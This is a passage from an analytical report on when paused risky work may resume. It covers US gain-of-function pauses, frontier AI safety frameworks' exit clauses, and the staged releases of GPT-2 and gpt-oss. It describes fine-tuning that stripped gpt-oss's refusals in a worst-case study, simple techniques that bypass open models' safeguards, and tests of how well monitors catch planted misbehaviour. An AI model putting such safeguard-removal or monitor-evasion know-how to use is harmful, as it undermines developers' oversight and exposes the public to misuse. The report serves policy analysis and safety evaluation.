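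The review body was due by 18 October 2026 and the guidance for research institutions by 17 November, though another passage gives departments until 16 January 2027 to issue their own guidance. It is unclear whether the agencies met the autumn deadlines. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed the projects as paused in early September, and there is no public sign that any suspended project has resumed. By mid-November the tuberculosis awards had been on hold for about 16 months.

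### The two pauses compared

| | First pause, 2014 to 2017 | Second pause, from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Accidents in government laboratories, after a dispute over bird flu experiments | COVID-19, US funding of foreign laboratories, and distrust of existing oversight |
| Scope | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses; 21 projects, of which 10 received exemptions | Any infectious agent or toxin, with seven listed outcomes; at least 40 NIH awards, with no exception requests accepted |
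| Stated end condition | A new policy, following a study of risks and benefits | A new policy; since July 2026, also agency guidance and a review body |
| Evidence gathered | The Gryphon study, an ethics paper and public meetings | No study of risks and benefits; consultation on laboratory safety in general |

The condition for ending the second pause is more closely related to its trigger than it was for the first. The government's main complaint in 2025 was weak oversight, and the pause ends when stronger oversight is in place. The accidents of 2014 had little to do with the policy that ended the first pause. The second condition is also slightly more demanding. NIH lifted the first pause in 2017 before anyone had used the new framework. This time a review body has to exist first, although nobody has to show that it can identify dangerous projects.

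The second pause relied less on evidence than the first. The 2025 order required no study of risks and benefits, and the 2026 policy cites none for its conclusion that some research is never worth the risk. The review during the first pause took 19 months and still produced no reliable estimate of the danger, which is a fair argument against building another thousand-page model. It is not an argument against collecting the accident records whose absence had made the first model so uncertain.

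NIH started separate work that might eventually help, but the end of the pause does not depend on it. In September 2025 it began revising its general biosafety rules, and it held six regional listening sessions and received more than 200 comments. The draft it released in August 2026 included templates for reporting laboratory incidents.

### Correcting a failed lifting, or stopping useful work

Supporters of the second pause argue that the first one should not have ended as it did. Britschgi points to the Wuhan coronavirus work, which avoided both the 2014 pause and review by the HHS panel, and notes that the 2024 policy still let funding agencies decide which experiments needed closer scrutiny. Britschgi also writes that the panel let almost all the projects it saw go ahead unmodified, but ASPR's record of the four reviews contradicts this. The complaint about projects that never reached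 the panel is much stronger. Senator Rand Paul, who called the June suspensions "excellent news" according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*, has proposed an independent agency to review risky research before any department funds it. This would separate reviewers from funders more than the 2026 policy does.

Critics of the pause argued that the government had stopped useful research without examining it. In its letter, the ASM pointed out that the suspended work had already passed several layers of review, and warned that the suspensions would drive researchers out of the field. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP in July 2026 that the country should invest in safer facilities and training "rather than taking the risk of prohibiting research to detect, prevent, and treat illness." Existing reviews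 are weaker evidence than the ASM implied, since the experiments that started the controversy in 2011 had also passed peer review. The evidence was stronger for the tuberculosis studies, because NIH's own staff had compared them with the new definition and found that they did not meet it.

These views are mostly about different projects, so they conflict less than they seem to. The failures after 2017 are a good reason to require audits and reviewers outside the funding agency. They may also justify holding back new experiments on potential pandemic viruses until both exist, but they are a poor reason to suspend tuberculosis research for more than a year. NIH could have allowed exceptions, as the order permitted, and asked outside experts to check its staff's shorter list within weeks. That would have tested whether the staff were being too lenient, which was the worry, while letting the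 safe projects continue.

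## What AI safety frameworks require before work or release resumes

The US government tied the end of each gain-of-function pause to a policy that nobody had yet written. AI developers had a chance to do better because the leading ones had published rules for dangerous models before most of the restrictions of 2026. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation research group METR, lists twelve such policies and describes their aim as keeping risk at "an acceptable level". How much these rules help end a restriction depends on what counts as acceptable and who decides.

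### The conditions for proceeding

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a lower capability threshold, High, and an upper one, Critical. OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks. A model that reaches Critical must meet the same standard during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

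OpenAI promises to halt further development of such a model until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard" (policy quoted in Fortune, 2026). Read literally, this clause only requires OpenAI to write a standard. The separate duty to minimise risk during development obliges the company to put the safeguards in place. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced in August that a coming model, Astra, might be Critical and that the company would revise the framework.

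The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

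The industry-wide standard is usually a "strong argument" that a particular harm will not become significantly more likely. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, the developer should show that neither ordinary use nor theft of the model would make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it. For more advanced capabilities, it says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It still commits to delaying a model in some situations, which depend on its competitors, and may choose to pause in others.

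Google DeepMind requires a safety case. According to an analysis by ConductAtlas, this argument must show that the company has reduced severe risks to an "acceptable level", and a corporate governance body must approve it before general release. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April. An earlier update (Google DeepMind, 2025) extended safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research, because such models can be dangerous before customers have access.

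The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories define tiers of risk in advance, mostly in terms of what a model can do, and explain how they will judge whether the risk is acceptable. They may develop, market or use a model only if they find its risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must take steps such as restricting the model or adding safeguards, and make sure the risks are acceptable before they proceed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* follows this structure, with a formal step for accepting risks and separate tiers for cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

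The code also requires a safety margin that allows for tests that understate a model's abilities, for later improvements, and for safeguards that work less well than expected. This is sensible, but the developer chooses the size of the margin.

### Who decides and what they publish

| Rules | Who decides | What outsiders learn |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Company leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee | Test results, safeguards and reasoning for major releases, with redactions |
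| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of the policy | A redacted Risk Report every three to six months, and separate analyses of significantly more capable models |
| Google DeepMind | A corporate governance body | The 2025 framework aimed to inform governments of unmitigated, material risks to public safety |
| EU code | The developer, under the supervision of the European AI Office | Reports for the AI Office; public summaries where necessary to assess or reduce risk |

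Under all four sets of rules, the developer makes the first decision about its own model. OpenAI's disclosure rule applies only to major deployments, so its framework does not require the company to publish its reasons for restarting a training run, though it has sometimes done so. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest update to Google's framework, calls the new governance section thin and criticises the continued reliance on internal judgement.

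Anthropic describes its checks in the most detail. At least 200 employees must receive the unredacted Risk Report, and staff can report violations anonymously. The company must also commission an outside review if a report covers a model that can largely automate AI research and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. The reviewers must not have a financial stake in Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, must approve them.

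These reviewers can criticise a decision but cannot block it. They receive the report at about the same time as the board, after the chief executive has approved it, and have 30 days to comment, so their objections may arrive after the company has acted. Anthropic says it will try to have the review finished earlier and may later require this. It has also begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access like that of employees. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes making embedded evaluators a principle of AI legislation. Such evaluators could at least see the evidence before a decision, when objections are most useful.

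### When a rival has a comparable model

OpenAI added a clause about competitors in April 2025. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported that the company might change its requirements if another laboratory released a dangerous system without similar protections. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the release, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

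This is stricter than allowing OpenAI to match the least careful company. But if that company has hardly any safeguards, being more protective is easy, and most of the protection comes from OpenAI's judgement about overall risk. That judgement is a marginal risk argument, so it has all the problems of choosing a baseline.

Anthropic's competitor clauses are broader. It argues that if one company paused while less careful ones continued, the careless would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. One executive told *Time* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported. The current policy commits Anthropic to delaying development or release in two situations, both involving models that cross its threshold for automating AI research:

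- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

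In the first situation, a rival's progress can end the delay. Another company catching up would not make Anthropic's model any safer, and there would then be two dangerous models instead of one. Anthropic could reasonably argue that a longer delay would no longer keep the capability out of the world, but that is not evidence that its model is safe.

Both commitments also depend on information that competitors have good reason to keep secret, and Anthropic admits that it will often be unable to tell whether either situation applies. Because it must delay only if it has "clear" or "strong" evidence, it can usually continue when it is uncertain. But two requirements make the marginal risk argument harder to use casually. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report, and Anthropic must describe the competition and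 what it has done to seek regulation.

Google DeepMind takes a milder position on security, acknowledging that its measures deliver their full benefit only if the industry adopts them broadly.

### Whether the exit clauses are circular

In August 2026, critics objected that the frameworks explain the reasons for halting in some detail but define the conditions for resuming circularly. A company may resume when its safeguards are adequate, but the frameworks describe adequate safeguards only as ones good enough to resume. This objection applies well to OpenAI's Critical clause, because the April 2025 framework does not set out the "Critical standard" that the new safeguards must meet. Such wording is common across the industry. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes capability thresholds as levels that would pose intolerable risk "in the absence of sufficient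 safeguards", a phrase that does not specify which safeguards would be sufficient.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is more precise than any of the requirements for safeguards, where the developer needs a "strong argument". One way to cross the threshold is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Another is for AI progress to double in speed, at least plausibly because of automation. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9-fold, so two years of progress in one would be a gain of 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

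The critics somewhat overstate how clear the triggers are. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold, but acknowledged that ruling it out required more subjective assessments than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). The company has since revised the definition twice. A vague trigger is less of a problem if a developer can act on suspicion, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, but a vague exit clause gives outsiders no way to show that a company resumed too early.

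The best counterexample is security against theft. In 2024 RAND, a US research institute, defined five security levels by the attackers a developer should be able to withstand. The first covers amateurs, the third includes criminal gangs and insiders, the fourth covers the more routine operations of the most capable states, and the fifth covers those states' highest-priority operations. Anthropic writes that protecting models that could replace world-leading weapons specialists would probably require security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", the fourth level. Google DeepMind also uses the RAND levels. An outside team could test a company against such a standard, and the company could not pass by changing its own definition of "adequate".

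But these levels cover only model theft, not customers who get past safeguards or models that act against their developers' wishes. The fourth level is the clearest exit criterion in Anthropic's policy, but Anthropic lists it among its recommendations for the industry, which it does not commit to following alone.

Anthropic's plans contain some weaker counterexamples. The company promises that its classifiers against chemical and biological misuse will stay at least as robust as the first version. Testers could check this by running the same attacks against the first and current versions. But this would not show that the first version was good enough, and a safeguard that fails just as often allows more harm when the model is more capable. Anthropic also wants its internal red team to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders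 for reporting flaws. This can also be measured, but the goal is easier to meet if the bounties attract few skilled people.

"Circular" accurately describes OpenAI's Critical clause but overstates the problem with the other rules. Those rules mostly name the harm to prevent and the people to stop, without specifying how much remaining risk is acceptable or what evidence would prove that the safeguards work. This omission is serious, but a developer can fix it without rewriting the whole framework.

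### Why developers leave the standard open

Anthropic's main reason is that nobody can yet specify in detail which tests or safeguards future models will need. Earlier versions of its policy listed required controls for each level, and the company found such lists "overly rigid" for future models. Specific testing rules also caused problems in practice. The first policy called for a sixfold buffer between tested models and dangerous ones, but Anthropic later reported that its methods could not confidently predict such a buffer. A three-month testing schedule had also led teams to favor frequent evaluations over thorough ones.

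Precise rules make violations easier to identify. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late. It could identify this small failure because its policy specified an interval between evaluations, which it then extended to six months. A developer could not report a similar failure under a rule that requires a strong argument, because there would be no date or number to check against.

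OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration because each new level of capability brings new and complex behaviour, which makes aviation's standard of rigour hard to reach.

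Some critics think safety cases can't yet support these decisions. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Westover expects that auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgement under heavy pressure to approve, so companies would carry on much as before, but "with a stamp of approval". This is a good objection to treating a completed safety case as proof, but a weaker objection to requiring one, since a written argument at least lets others look for mistakes.

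The developers' reasons justify leaving out detailed lists of controls for models that do not exist yet, but not leaving the standard open until they decide whether to resume work or release. Once a company has halted a particular model, it knows a good deal about the danger, so it can publish the result it will require before running the deciding tests. Medical researchers similarly register a trial's main outcome in advance so that they can't choose a more flattering measure after seeing the data. If the standard later turns out to be wrong, the company can change it and explain why.

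### A higher bar for resuming than for stopping

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a rule for resuming paused work in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). When a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain work and notifies other developers, who pause related work too. The developers then study the capability, put precautions in place, and resume only when they reach a safety threshold more demanding than the one that triggered the pause.

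A simplified example shows the advantage of a stricter bar for resuming than for halting. Suppose a company halts a model if more than 1% of 300 attempted attacks succeed, which means four or more. It then improves the safeguard, but the true failure rate is still 1.2%. If the bar for resuming is the same, the safeguard has a 51% chance of passing, since it can have up to three failures. If the company allows at most one failure, that chance falls to 12%.

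| Bar for resuming | Chance of passing one test | Chance of passing at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| Three or fewer failures | 51% | 97% |
| One failure or none | 12% | 48% |
| No failures | 3% | 13% |

The last column shows that a stricter bar is not enough if the company can repeat the test until it passes. An exit rule also has to limit retests or pool all the results. The example assumes that the test attacks are independent and resemble real ones, so the actual situation is probably worse.

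A higher bar also keeps some adequately protected models restricted for longer. That delay is easier to accept if rivals are paused too, as in Alaga and Schuett's scheme, though they warn that an agreement among competitors to stop work could violate antitrust law. They specify which bar should be higher, but not how high either should be or what counts as adequate precautions for each dangerous capability.

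Each developer sets its own thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, offers methods and proposals for making them more consistent. Common thresholds would stop a company from avoiding a halt by defining danger differently from its rivals. To settle when to resume, developers would also need to agree on how to measure safeguards.

Another possible condition is a fixed waiting period. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes that developers file a digital fingerprint of each new version of a covered model with an auditor, then use that version only for safety testing until the period ends. The period might start at 10 days and possibly rise to 90. An auditor could easily verify the dates, and companies would have less reason to rush their tests. But a waiting period guarantees only time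 for testing. It would need to be combined with a required test result, because otherwise a model that did badly in testing could still go into use when the period ended.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

In late November 2026, OpenAI suggested industry-wide limits on AI models. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki wanted companies to use perplexity as a shared measure of progress. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", but said it was imperative to keep building smarter AI.

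The proposal's two principles are that the limits should change over time and that developers should have to show that "sufficient safeguards are in place" before they go beyond each successive capability threshold. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) adds that the limits would move as confidence in safety improves and as people's own capabilities grow. OpenAI wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model. It argues for a shared rule because a laboratory that holds back alone may fall behind others, the same problem that led Anthropic to abandon its unilateral commitment.

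Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model assigns probability *p*ᵢ to the *i*th word that actually appears in a passage of *N* words, then:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight equally likely words. A lower number means better prediction. (Real models predict fragments of words, but the calculation is the same.)

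Perplexity changes fairly smoothly as models improve, so companies could agree on thresholds before anyone reached them. Comparisons between models are fair only if everyone uses the same hidden text and adjusts for differences in how models divide words. Perplexity can also miss gains from tools or from training in particular skills, such as hacking, so OpenAI would use it alongside other tests. More importantly, perplexity can indicate when a company must stop for a check, but not whether the company's safeguards work.

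The proposal does not specify the exact threshold or what a developer must do to pass the check. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education technology, dismissed it as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". This is a fair description of the exit rule so far, but too harsh on the idea of a common stopping point, which would remove one of the main excuses for relaxing safeguards. The exit rule's test of "sufficient safeguards" is nearly the same as the one in OpenAI's 2025 framework, and if the limits rise with confidence in safety, much depends on whose confidence counts. The choice of monitoring as the first check is more useful, because outsiders could plant known misbehaviour in a model's records and measure how much of it the monitors catch. OpenAI and its rivals would still have to agree on how much the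 monitors may miss.

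## Downloadable models: GPT-2 in 2019 and gpt-oss in 2025

Monitoring, classifiers and most of the other safeguards in these frameworks work only while a developer runs the model on its own computers. Once the developer publishes the weights, it can no longer monitor the model's use, ban users, fix safeguards or withdraw the model. OpenAI has twice held back a model and then published its weights. In 2019, it released progressively larger versions of GPT-2 over nine months and looked for misuse between releases. In 2025, before publishing gpt-oss, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the model.

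### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers also called weights, and was trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It was primitive by today's standards. It sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and people usually needed a few tries to get a good sample. But it wrote more coherent text than earlier models. OpenAI worried in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. The company published a much smaller version and withheld the full model, the training code and the data.

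OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew other researchers could build a similar model, but it wanted to limit how many would do so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the aim as gaining time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

The company promised to discuss the strategy again in six months but set no criteria for lifting the restrictions. In May it listed the factors it was weighing, including how easily people could produce coherent text with each version, how soon others would publish similar models, signs of misuse, and demand for beneficial uses. It did not say what result on any of these would justify the next release.

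| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Some of the reasons OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Much less capable than the full model |
| May | 355 million | Less open to misuse than the full model; many others could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | Early results from partners; more than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | Little more convincing than the August version; no strong evidence of misuse |

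Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) dates the last release to 5 November.

### What OpenAI learned between the releases

Four research institutions studied the larger versions of GPT-2 before the public could use them. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) reports the results alongside OpenAI's own work.

Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of news stories written by GPT-2. The average scores out of 10 were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI said the small final increase made it more inclined to release the full model. The increase looked small, at 0.19 points, because OpenAI was comparing the full model with the 774-million version, which it had released three months earlier, in August.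 The increase over the 355-million version, released in May, was 0.84 points.

The other findings were less reassuring. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and found it could produce consistent propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's best detector recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a detector in real use would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate.

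The difference matters because people wrote most of the text online. If 1% of a million posts were machine-written and a detector classified 95% of each kind correctly, it would flag 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts, but also 49,500 of the 990,000 human ones. Only 16% of its flags would be correct. At 99.9% accuracy, 91% of its flags would be correct. OpenAI never made accurate detection a condition of release, and it acknowledged that platforms would also need human judgement and other clues, such as how fast an account was posting.

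The company also watched public forums where people had organised disinformation and harassment campaigns. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people with little technical understanding, and this had declined by mid-May. Nobody appeared to be writing the software that a large spam or phishing operation would need. But Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they could not see what governments and sophisticated criminals, the groups most able to misuse the model, were doing. Most would-be abusers also had access only to the smaller versions. The monitoring was therefore good evidence that amateurs had not caused a wave of abuse with those versions, but it revealed little about what would follow the release of the full one.

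### Whether the caution was warranted

OpenAI's strongest reason for the final release was that withholding the model no longer achieved much. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that motivated people could replicate GPT-2 because OpenAI had already described it and published smaller versions. Others had released larger language models since August. OpenAI nevertheless kept to its schedule to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

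Researchers disagreed about the restriction while it lasted. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen published a replica of GPT-2 in August 2019, partly to show that others could build one. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish his own replica but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington cautiously released their news-writing model, GROVER. Its creators argued that releasing large text generators helps defenders, because GROVER was good at detecting its own output.

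That argument weakened when OpenAI later found that a model not designed to write text detected GPT-2's output better than a version of GPT-2 of similar size. Defenders therefore needed samples of GPT-2's writing more than GPT-2 itself, and OpenAI had published samples from all four versions in May.

Nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had published the full model in February, so the lack of visible misuse does not prove that the caution was unnecessary. The short delay produced useful research on detection and was a reasonable choice for a company that couldn't predict the harm, but the studies did little to show that the harm would be small. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that the decision caused debate but that some researchers still recommended staged release. It also reports that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, leaked 12 days after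 its developer began a staged release in 2022.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, but it could not undo any of them. If criminals had started using the August version, OpenAI could have cancelled the November release, but it could not have recalled the copies they already had.

### The delay of gpt-oss

In July 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, postponed the imminent release of gpt-oss, the company's first open-weight language model since GPT-2. He wrote on X that the company needed time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, and that it could not take the weights back once they were out. He did not give a new release date or say what test results the model would need. OpenAI released it on 5 August, less than four weeks later.

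The company published its main evidence the same month. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compares gpt-oss's capabilities with those of existing models and estimates how much more capable an attacker could make it through further training. The outside testers had finished before two of the rival models came out in July, so some of this work was complete by about the time of the postponement.

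### Why the tests removed the safeguards

Developers of earlier open models had usually reported how often the model refused harmful requests. This measure is of little use when users can train the model to stop refusing. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss this way and brought its refusal rate close to zero while preserving its general abilities.

Refusals can cause a test of the released version to understate a model's capabilities. On a set of long biology questions written with Gryphon Scientific, the firm that had assessed gain-of-function research for NIH, the released model scored about 0% because it refused to answer. After further training, it scored above the human experts' baseline of 20%.

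A safety case for an open model therefore has to show that the model would be acceptably safe even after a user removed its safeguards. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the safeguards of recent open models barely hindered its tests.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data can still work as a precaution after a model is published, because the model never learned the material. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's data and roughly halved the share of several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose training data had not been cut in this way. The reduction seems to have had little effect.

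### What the worst-case study found

The researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They trained versions of gpt-oss to perform as well as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. They left out the third danger tracked under OpenAI's framework, AI that improves itself, because they thought gpt-oss was far from the threshold and extra training was unlikely to change that.

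The researchers judged whether these versions reached High, the lower of OpenAI's two capability thresholds, by comparing them with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High. In biology, High means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The retrained gpt-oss was slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and worse on the others. In cybersecurity it never did better than o3. On simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long series of steps, every model failed completely without hints from the testers.

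The biology tests also included three other open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the four, but on most tests at least one of the others scored about as well as gpt-oss had before the extra training. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to freely available biological capabilities without substantially advancing them. The cybersecurity tests compared gpt-oss only with o3, so they provide less evidence about what it added to the capabilities of existing open models.

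SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. The retrained model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with web access. METR and Daniel Kang, a researcher who studies hacking by AI systems, gave feedback on the study. This outside work made the evidence more credible, but OpenAI designed most of the tests, ran them and made the decision.

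### How far the study supports the release

The case was stronger for cybersecurity than for biology. A model that can't complete a simplified attack without hints is unlikely to carry out a complex real one, and extra training barely helped gpt-oss. In biology, the conclusion depended on o3 being safely below High. OpenAI had recently begun treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, so its closed models were already close to the threshold or past it, and a score similar to o3's left little room for error.

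The researchers probably overestimated how much more dangerous gpt-oss was than rival open models, because they did not give those models the same extra training. But they also had fairly little specialised training data and used simple tools, and they acknowledged that an attacker with better data and tools might get more out of gpt-oss. Some results were too noisy to show whether two models differed.

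An attacker also has much longer than the researchers did. The study could measure only what was possible in 2025, but the weights will still be available when better tools and training methods exist. A developer that hosts its model can repeat the tests and tighten its safeguards as methods improve, while one that has published the weights can do little about what later tests show, so it needs a larger safety margin at the start.

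Wallace and colleagues also warned that, as the baseline moved, a series of open releases could reach High capability "even without any clear step change improvements." They expected even small open models might reach High if progress continued.

### How far open models are behind

By 2026 the most capable open models came from Chinese companies, and some commentators thought these models had made restrictions on closed models futile. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". Uren described a hacker of questionable skill who had attacked at least 14 companies with two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and argued that the hacker could now do the same with an open model on his own computer. Uren concluded that governments should concentrate on improving computer security.

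Researchers can measure how soon an open model catches up with closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked for the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched each open model's overall score. At the research group Epoch AI, Edwards and Emberson (2026) also compared general ability in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, and Lee and Barry (2026) compared cyber ability in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AISI ran its own cyber tests.

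| Estimate | Ability | Open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General | Average of the leaders since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo, the US leader | 177 days |

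These gaps grow each day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December.

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, possibly because developers can prepare for tests they have seen. Raschka also points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. This is especially important for restricted models, which may be missing from the public comparison altogether.

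### Whether a rival's release ends the case for restriction

The estimates support a weaker claim than Uren's. If open models are three to seven months behind closed ones, restricting a closed model can still delay the spread of its abilities, but not for long. AISI regards that delay as time for defenders to prepare.

Uren was also early. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the leading open model in June 2026, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was still significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. Its successor, GLM-5.3, came much closer to the model in Uren's title. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks by itself, as Claude Mythos Preview could when Anthropic announced it in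 April. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of the paper's tests.

They work for Anthropic, which had restricted Mythos Preview, and argue that the restriction gave defenders a useful head start. Defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in that time. This helps, but users are protected only once they install the fixes. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) showed that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks for about $1,000 each from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The value of a few months' delay therefore depends on how many fixes people install before it ends.

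The case for restricting an older closed model becomes much weaker once an open model is comparable in the dangerous ability. In late 2026, open models seemed to be about three months behind closed ones by overall score, but the gap in cybersecurity was six or seven months. A developer that relied on the overall score could lift a cyber restriction months too early.

The argument also doesn't extend to the developer's newest model. GLM-5.3 is a reason to reconsider limits on models at the level of Mythos Preview, but it doesn't give attackers the abilities of a stronger successor. Nor does it justify lifting restrictions on biological capabilities. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber tests, and none of the estimates measures a gap in biology separately. Some evidence suggests that open models have weaker safeguards in biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2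 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it used for comparison. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI found that the model refused none of the hazardous biology or hacking tasks. But answering every question doesn't necessarily mean giving a novice useful help.

A rival's open model is a better reason to relax limits on a hosted model than to publish another set of weights, because the developer of a hosted model can restore the limits if the comparison turns out to be wrong. When Amazon released Ergo's weights on 1 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro had been available for almost a month and had a higher overall score, 337 to 323. On that measure Ergo added little to what people could already download, much as OpenAI had argued for gpt-oss. But a model with a lower overall score could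 still be better at something dangerous, or attackers could make it so with further training. Checking this would require testing Ergo as OpenAI tested gpt-oss, with the safeguards removed and extra training added, and giving the rival models the same extra training.

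## Claude Mythos and Gemini 4 Argon: release to selected partners first

Anthropic widened access to its Claude Mythos models, which it hosts itself, in steps over several months of 2026. Google did much the same with Gemini 4 Argon in 13 days.

### Why Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview

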